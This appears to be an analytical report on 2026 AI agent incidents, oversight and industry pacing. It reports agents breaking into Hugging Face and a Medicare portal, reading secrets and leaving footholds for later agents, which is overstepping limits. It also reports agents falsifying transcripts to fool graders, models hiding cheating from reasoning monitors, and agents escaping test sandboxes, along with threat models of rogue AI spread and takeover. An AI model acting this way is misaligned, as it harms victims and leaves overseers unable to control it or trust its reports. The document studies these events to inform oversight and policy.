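OpenAI's own systems also came under attack. According to the company's technical report, a monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

OpenAI took ten days to stop everything, even though it owned the models, controlled the machines and wanted to stop. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible, but they then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

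Recovery had also been incomplete. The rebuilding on 5 and 6 July removed the first message board, but agents had a new one within days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. An AI system can therefore cause further trouble after it is no longer active, if it leaves behind something useful to the next one.

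OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the tests at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe, which wasn't obvious at the time. OpenAI is also building tools that can end a test automatically if nobody responds.

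### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its records of earlier tests and training. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened.

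OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on released government messages, on 10 September the company emailed an address that receives security tips from the public. Staff at the responsible agency opened the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

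OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Nobody intervened in the Medicare case, because it was over before anybody knew about it. The harm was small because the agent happened to reach a portal meant for publishing statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. An agent that broke into a hospital's live systems could have done serious damage in 55 days.

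### Anthropic and the British tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the public knew. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's incident had encouraged other companies to look for similar breaches. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

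In July, during test runs by Britain's AISI, an agent submitted a malicious contribution to an open-source project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. Maintainers routinely review contributions from strangers. They can catch a malicious one before it does any harm, without knowing whether a human or an AI system sent it.

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Time from first breach to disclosure |
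|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 5 days (10 for OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, from old records | 84 days until it told the government |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| AISI's test runs | An open-source maintainer | None, because the maintainer refused the contribution |

In the Medicare case, the slowest step was noticing the problem. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI noticed the problem early but didn't understand it. Stopping the agents was comparatively easy in both cases, because they ran on their developer's computers and didn't prevent staff from switching them off.

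How quickly a company responds still matters, however. Once agents could run their own commands on one Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain control over several groups of machines. A company can interrupt an attack of that length if it responds to an alert within five and a half hours, but not if it takes 55 days to notice the attack.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

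Companies often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves or supervises what an AI system does. Psychologists have studied this arrangement for decades in aircraft, factories and hospitals. They have found that people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task to test whether people catch a computer aid's mistakes. Participants without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the events they had to watch for. Participants with a highly reliable aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about two thirds of the time, although the other instruments, which were completely reliable, showed that it was wrong.

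Experts are better at catching an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience assessed about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced assessed about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

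These studies tested people using a fallible aid, not people guarding against an AI system with aims of its own. They probably understate how hard that is, because such a system, unlike a cockpit instrument, might try to look trustworthy.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 93% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of them. The useful figure would be the share of dangerous requests that users approve, which the 93% doesn't measure. But users who have approved a thousand requests without regretting it have little reason to read the next one closely.

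People seem to supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention as long as mistakes are visible and reversible.

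False alarms create a similar problem. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million test runs, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 95 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless runs. Staff receive about 10,000 false alarms and 95 real ones, so more than 99% of the alerts are false. A rule that tells people to pause whenever they are unsure would cause frequent delays, and they would soon feel pressure to resolve their doubts more quickly. The monitor has to be extremely accurate, or several different checks have to agree before it alerts staff.

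### Relying on AI to watch AI

There is too much activity for people to read, so AI models do much of the reading. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for incidents of this kind, using around 7,000 chips and spending more than $500,000 a day.

Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but weren't confident they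 would have noticed any. They said they couldn't have done the work in that time without AI.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications investigators found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the test's grading software rather than at people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, investigators need a copy of the evidence that the system under investigation can't change.

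Their brief excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what the company planned to fix. They also had no access to the model mainly responsible. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Without such access, outsiders can establish what the agents did but not how likely they are to do it again.

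### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

A reasoning model writes out its working before it acts, and developers can have another model read this text for signs of trouble. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote in its working about what the group was doing, "This is arguably unauthorized." Others wrote that the attack was wrong and refused to join.

OpenAI had monitors of this kind, but didn't run them on the tests that led to the attack. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI had refined that system with knowledge of the incident, so the incident isn't an independent test of it. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they had an alert and let the test continue.

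The larger worry is that monitoring a model's written reasoning may be becoming less effective. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers mostly reward a model for its results, so there is no guarantee that its written reasoning will stay complete or easy to follow. Punishing a model for suspicious-looking reasoning can make monitoring even harder. Baker and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that after too much training of this kind, a model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

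Developers can still monitor what an AI system does, such as which computers it contacts and which files it opens. All of OpenAI's alerts in June and July came from this kind of monitoring. It doesn't depend on honest reasoning, but it usually gives less warning, because a plan appears in the system's written reasoning before it appears in network traffic. If the reasoning became unreadable, people would lose some of the time the 30-minute rule is meant to use.

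### If a system is already loose

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents reached other companies' computers, but OpenAI could end their work by stopping jobs on its own computers. That would not be enough if an AI system had copied itself to machines its developer didn't control. People would then have to find the copies or cut off the machines they run on.

Each copy of an AI system needs electricity and suitable chips, and the most capable models need a lot of both. This limits the number of places where a copy could run undetected, and the owner of a data centre can disconnect it from the network or turn off its power. How much disruption this causes depends on who else uses the data centre. Turning off a research cluster delays some research, while turning off a large commercial data centre could interrupt unrelated banks, shops and hospitals.

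The harm from disconnecting machines rises steeply with scale. Disconnecting a whole country from the internet would disrupt payments, deliveries and emergency services, and it would hinder the people coordinating the response. It could also fail, since a copy of the AI on a disconnected machine might resume when the connection returned. The problem gets worse as software improves, because a model of the same ability can then run on fewer chips and so in more places.

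Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, assessed the most drastic options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). These were electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI systems that would fight the rogue one. He found that existing options might not work against an AI system that had spread around the world, and that the drastic ones could themselves cause very great harm.

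A government would probably hesitate to use any of these measures, and rightly, because acting on a false alarm could cause a disaster. But waiting for enough evidence to justify acting would give the system longer to spread. People can decide some of this in advance, such as who may order a data centre to disconnect and on what evidence.

### Warning shots

The incidents of 2026 support an optimistic reading. People contained every one of them or found that it had already ended, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The Hugging Face attack happened in tests where OpenAI had deliberately turned off many of its usual safeguards. The company later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

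The companies also changed their practices. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also paused some of its work while it made repairs. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. When it found another breach in Australia, it informed the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It had previously taken 84 days. Kwon said that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting, which would no longer let the company choose to wait until it had more facts.

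The same incidents also give reasons for pessimism. People noticed them late, and in the most serious case it was the victim who noticed. Containment was partly luck, and the agents weren't trying to do lasting damage or hide from people. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

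Both readings are reasonable, because the optimistic one is about how people respond once they know of a problem and the pessimistic one is about whether they will know in time. The record of 2026 is fairly good on how people respond. Improved monitoring could settle the question either way over the next year or two, depending on whether the time people need to notice and stop an agent falls faster than the time the agent needs to do serious harm.

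The record of containment is also less complete than it appears, because it includes only incidents that somebody found. The Medicare breach is in it only because OpenAI went back through its old records, and in October the company was still reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025.

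## Whether companies and governments slow down in time

A company that discovers its AI agents have gotten into someone else's computers can repair its monitoring and carry on, or stop some of its work until the repairs are done. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026, and their chief executives then called for the whole industry to slow down. Deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities is usually called pacing.

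A slowdown needs a trigger, such as a failed safety test or a break-in. Somebody with authority has to stop the work, and other people need a way to check that it has stopped. The people who stopped also need something useful to do with the time, or they will restart in the same position.

OpenAI paused training in September after an agent in a training run used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company could act at once because it owned the models and the machines. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their closed test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

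Checking was the weak part of this pause. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced only on 23 October that training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

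### Why it is hard to slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them. According to the statement, companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own.

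Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead stops for six weeks while its rivals continue, it loses half its lead. If it stops for four months, it falls behind. So two companies can keep racing even if each would prefer that both slow down.

An agreement to slow down helps only if the parties expect to lose by cheating. Suppose a company gains G by secretly carrying on, and has a probability p of being caught and losing L. It does better by keeping the agreement only if p × L is greater than G. If G is $10 billion and L is $30 billion, inspectors have to catch more than one cheat in three. At present p is low because outsiders can see very little of what an AI company trains, and L is small for a voluntary promise because breaking one brings little penalty beyond embarrassment.

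A company that thinks the AI race could kill its own staff and customers has less to gain from winning, and might gladly stop if it trusted its rivals to do the same. But it would still need a way to verify that they had stopped.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

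### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External hacking evaluations, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments, disclosed on 31 August |
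| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

None of these pauses stopped AI development at either company. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests to see how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Still, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

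OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits that staff had set for it in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Cancelling a release protects customers, but it doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can keep using the model internally.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more dangerous if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies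 agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes Sam Altman promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk saying that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

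The evaluators have had less access than the companies promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that both companies are doing something worthwhile by letting the evaluators in, but that even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect and find full access expensive and annoying.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei says that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and better alignment (getting a model to have the aims its developers intend) before it trained anything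 more capable.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of Anthropic engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

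*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical programmer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, listing it as a business risk in the October filing for its stock market listing. Two new models still came out on 9 November. The blogger nonetheless believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

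The delay may be real but achieve very little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The effect is presumably so small because research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods.

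Anthropic's other new rule gets less attention but probably matters more. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
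|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. They suggest that a short wait repeated for every model has more effect than one longer delay. The repeated wait slows the feedback loop because researchers have to work with an older model in the meantime. Its effect grows as progress speeds up, since a 75-day-old model is then further behind the newest one. The main weakness is an exemption for safety research, because much of that research also makes models more useful and Anthropic itself decides which work counts.

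OpenAI answered Amodei the same day with a different idea. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. People would have to enforce these limits, which would therefore have the same difficulties as any other agreement.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

In its main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a pledge is most needed in a close race, when a company has the strongest reasons to cut corners.

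In August, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which defines its danger thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite may be justified, since the old version didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. But a threshold is a poor trigger for slowing down if the company can move it when a model gets close.

ETV Bharat notes that METR was still measuring a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic when Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down. The speed-up began long before the essay, and Amodei was asking for limits on everyone, so his call is less hypocritical than it looks. But there is no evidence yet that the essay has slowed Anthropic down by more than a few days.

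In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Without a test that could show AI can't be built safely, the promise would never take effect.

### What governments could stop

A government can stop a training run only if it knows about the run and has legal authority over training as well as sales. No measure now in force in Europe or the United States clearly gives officials both the knowledge and the authority.

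| Measure | What it allows or requires | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate a model, demand safety measures, fine its maker and withdraw it from the market | Not directly |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties | No |
| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls and outside audits | No |
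| US-China channel | The two governments tell each other about incidents | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | An agency could block training, internal use or release | Yes, if Congress passed it |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and large companies would be reluctant to leave the European market. But an intelligence explosion could begin with a model that a company uses only internally, and it is unsettled how far the Act applies to such models. The Act also largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on sale.

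The American state laws mainly produce information. Chan and colleagues say current reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. Companies can also treat the paperwork as a formality. Zvi says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law but follows a different policy.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. It provides for an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. The channel with China, announced a few days earlier, could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding like the one Schneier imagined after the Hugging Face attack, but it gives neither country any power over the other's laboratories.

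Amodei's law would go much further by letting the government block a training run that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. He sees more promise in capping the compute that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could probably count chips more easily than decide whether a model was safe.

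Chan and colleagues think that governments need to prepare such powers in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Inspectors might work inside the companies, as they already do at American nuclear power plants. Governments could also limit how fast capabilities may rise, and arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs, which would be far less disruptive than turning off a whole data centre.

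They also warn that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. That would leave that company far ahead of the rest, one of the dangers pacing is meant to prevent.

Governments can act quickly when they already control a permit, as Texas did when it paused the start-up of large data centres. But Texas officials were worried about the power supply, and they had no say over what companies did with data centres that were already running.

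### Seven months without recombinant DNA

Scientists have stopped promising research before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

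In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The scientists also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to write guidelines.

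About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Some objected to any restriction. One of them was James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the letter. But the group agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions that matched their estimated risk, and to keep a few off limits. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium.

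The moratorium held for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI. Researchers knew exactly which experiments to avoid and had plenty of other work to do. They expected the pause to last only months, until the meeting. Many depended on public grants, so the NIH could later make its rules a condition of funding. Most importantly, a biologist gained almost nothing by cheating in secret, because success meant publishing a result, which would have revealed the offence. In the terms used earlier, G was close to zero and p was close to one.

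An AI company can keep a forbidden experiment secret and still profit from the better model it produces. The dangerous work is also hard to separate from the rest, because the same training run may improve both a model's medical knowledge and its ability to hack. And AI research has no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, which would make the work safe even if something escaped.

Berg wrote in a 2008 Nature essay, *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured*, that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. Corporate scientists already dominate AI research.

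In one respect, a slowdown in AI would be easier to monitor than the moratorium in biology, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres. A biologist could have broken the moratorium at an ordinary laboratory bench, whereas Epoch AI can track the biggest AI sites from satellite images. The images can't show what the chips are doing, but inspectors can use them to decide where to go.

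The early fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. The moratorium those fears prompted did little harm. A long halt to AI research could do far more if the fears behind it were equally exaggerated.

### Do forecasters forget that people react?

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks predictions of disaster often underestimate how hard people will work to prevent it. He called this error sleepwalk bias in *Sleepwalk Bias, Self-Defeating Predictions and Existential Risk* (2016), because the forecaster imagines people sleepwalking into a catastrophe they could see coming. One of his examples is the year 2000 problem, in which many old computer programs would have misread the new date. Programmers spent years fixing them, and little went wrong. Another is Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert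 a revolution.

The events of 2026 give this argument some support, because some AI companies acted on a warning before anything terrible happened. An attack that hurt nobody led to several pauses, new monitoring rules and a call to slow down from the head of a leading company.

But a reaction also has to be large enough and arrive in time. Suppose people take six months to respond to a warning. If the damage that AI systems could do doubles every six months, the danger will be twice as large by the time they respond. If it doubles every month, the danger will be 64 times as large. Faster AI progress therefore weakens Schubert's argument even if people are as alert as ever.

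Reacting in time also depends on having a warning. Programmers knew the date of the year 2000 problem decades ahead. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal gave no warning, and nobody reacted for weeks because nobody knew about it. People would have even less to react to if an AI system deliberately hid its aims until it could do serious harm. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a good reason to lower one's estimate of the risk from slow and visible dangers, such as the gradual handover of decisions to AI, but a much weaker reason for optimism about sudden ones.

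As Schubert's title hints, warnings are part of what makes people act, so predicting a disaster can prevent it. But fewer people would act if everyone relied on others to do so.

### Whether a delay only moves the date

Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI progress would help, even if companies and governments managed it. On Noahpinion, he argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will begin whenever AI reaches the necessary level. Halving the rate of progress might move that date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. Once the explosion began, he thinks human research on alignment would immediately fall behind, and the AI would decide its own aims.

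The arithmetic is right, but the last step counts against Smith's conclusion. If people can fix nothing once an explosion has started, they have to prepare every fix beforehand, which makes the years before it more valuable. Five extra years might be wasted, but he gives no reason to think they must be. Even if everybody dies anyway, five more years of life for eight billion people matters a great deal.

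Smith also treats pacing as a way to approach the threshold more slowly. But a waiting period or a cap on research compute would still apply after AI had crossed the threshold, and could slow the explosion itself. He could reply that companies would abandon such rules just when breaking them became most profitable, which is a serious objection. That objection is about enforcement, though, and doesn't show that a slowdown can only change the date.

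Amodei also thinks a pause would be more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He thinks today's models provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for, including alignment, more testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

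If AI would bring cures sooner, each year of slowdown means more deaths. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If safety researchers learn nothing during that year, the slowdown causes those deaths without any benefit.

People who favour a delay disagree most about how long it would have to be. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues think many years are necessary. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If China were determined to race regardless, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

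If the United States acts alone, it can delay AI progress by only about as long as its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would catch up in 6 to 14 months. If American companies went at half speed, catching up would take twice as long, but American progress would still end up only 6 to 14 months behind schedule. A 14-month delay is just about enough for Amodei's purposes, but far less than Lifland thinks people need.

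## How likely it is that every limit fails

A company can run short of chips, a regulator can refuse a licence, and an engineer can switch off a misbehaving system. Any one of these might prevent a catastrophe, so the risk depends on how often each limit fails and whether the limits tend to fail together.

Suppose four safeguards each fail half the time, independently of one another. All four then fail in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25% of cases.

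Now suppose the failures share a cause. In 30% of possible futures, AI progress is so fast that each safeguard fails with probability 0.9. In the other 70%, each fails with probability 0.33. Each safeguard still fails about half the time overall (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.33 ≈ 0.50), so someone who examined them one at a time wouldn't notice any difference. But the probability that all four fail is now about 20% (0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.33⁴), more than three times what it would be if the failures were independent.

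| Safeguard | Chance of failure if unconnected | Chance of failure with a shared cause, once the earlier ones have failed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 64% |
| Third | 50% | 76% |
| Fourth | 50% | 84% |
| All four | 6.25% | about 20% |

The chances get worse down the last column because each limit that fails is evidence of a fast future. One failure raises the probability of a fast future from 30% to 54%, and three raise it to 90%.

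### What could make the limits fail together

Speed is an obvious shared cause, because safety research, companies' monitoring and legislation can all fall behind at once.

Competition can also weaken several limits at once. It gives a company reasons to shorten its tests, give agents more access than its staff can supervise, and abandon a promise to slow down.

Deception by the AI systems might be the most dangerous shared cause of failure. A system that hid its aims well would pass tests for bad aims and give monitors little to flag. It would also avoid the small accidents that might persuade a government to act.

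Physical limits are less exposed to these causes, because deception doesn't make a chip factory open sooner. A chip shortage combined with a good monitoring system is therefore probably safer than two monitoring systems that rely on the same tests. But physical limits aren't completely independent, because better software gets more out of the same chips.

One failure can also make other limits stronger. The attack on Hugging Face, a failure of oversight, led to pauses and new rules. If the second safeguard in the example failed only 30% of the time after the first had failed, and the others still failed half the time, all four would fail in 3.75% of cases. A failure can strengthen other limits in this way only if people see it while they can still respond.

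### Four ways for humanity to survive

Most work on this risk asks how AI could destroy humanity. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead how humanity could survive. They find four main ways:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy us.
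- People can reliably detect and disable any systems that do have such a reason.

They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They also look a few thousand years ahead, which makes each kind of survival harder than it would be over a few decades.

Their case against scientific barriers relies heavily on this long horizon. They accept that AI might need new designs or more data than people can supply, but think this matters more over the next few decades than over the next few millennia. They add that AI may not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since millions of systems with roughly human abilities could come to control much of the economy and many weapons.

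A ban would work only if people agreed that AI is a threat, gave up its benefits and stopped rivals from cheating. A serious accident could persuade them, but the most persuasive accidents are also the least likely. Even repeated deaths may not be enough. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year and remain legal.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which preventing an accident leads to a worse one. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens, though they don't propose causing one.

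An attempted ban could also backfire. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) imagines that funding for AI research dries up after an accident, but AI still eventually becomes extremely powerful, mostly by improving itself. Researchers would then have to control it with outdated methods.

### Whether conflict means destruction

Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI systems will have harmless goals. Companies will train AI workers to promote the interests of some people over others. AI systems will need scarce resources and may resist human control. Even if a system had no interest in humanity and flew off into space, companies would build another that they could use.

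Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Countries have conflicting goals too, and mostly don't annihilate each other. He adds that wanting some power is very different from wanting as much as possible. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more power isn't always in his interest. To show that AI threatens humanity, one would have to show that for a wide range of goals, a system's best plan is to seek power even if this destroys us.

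Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining power. Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of this idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

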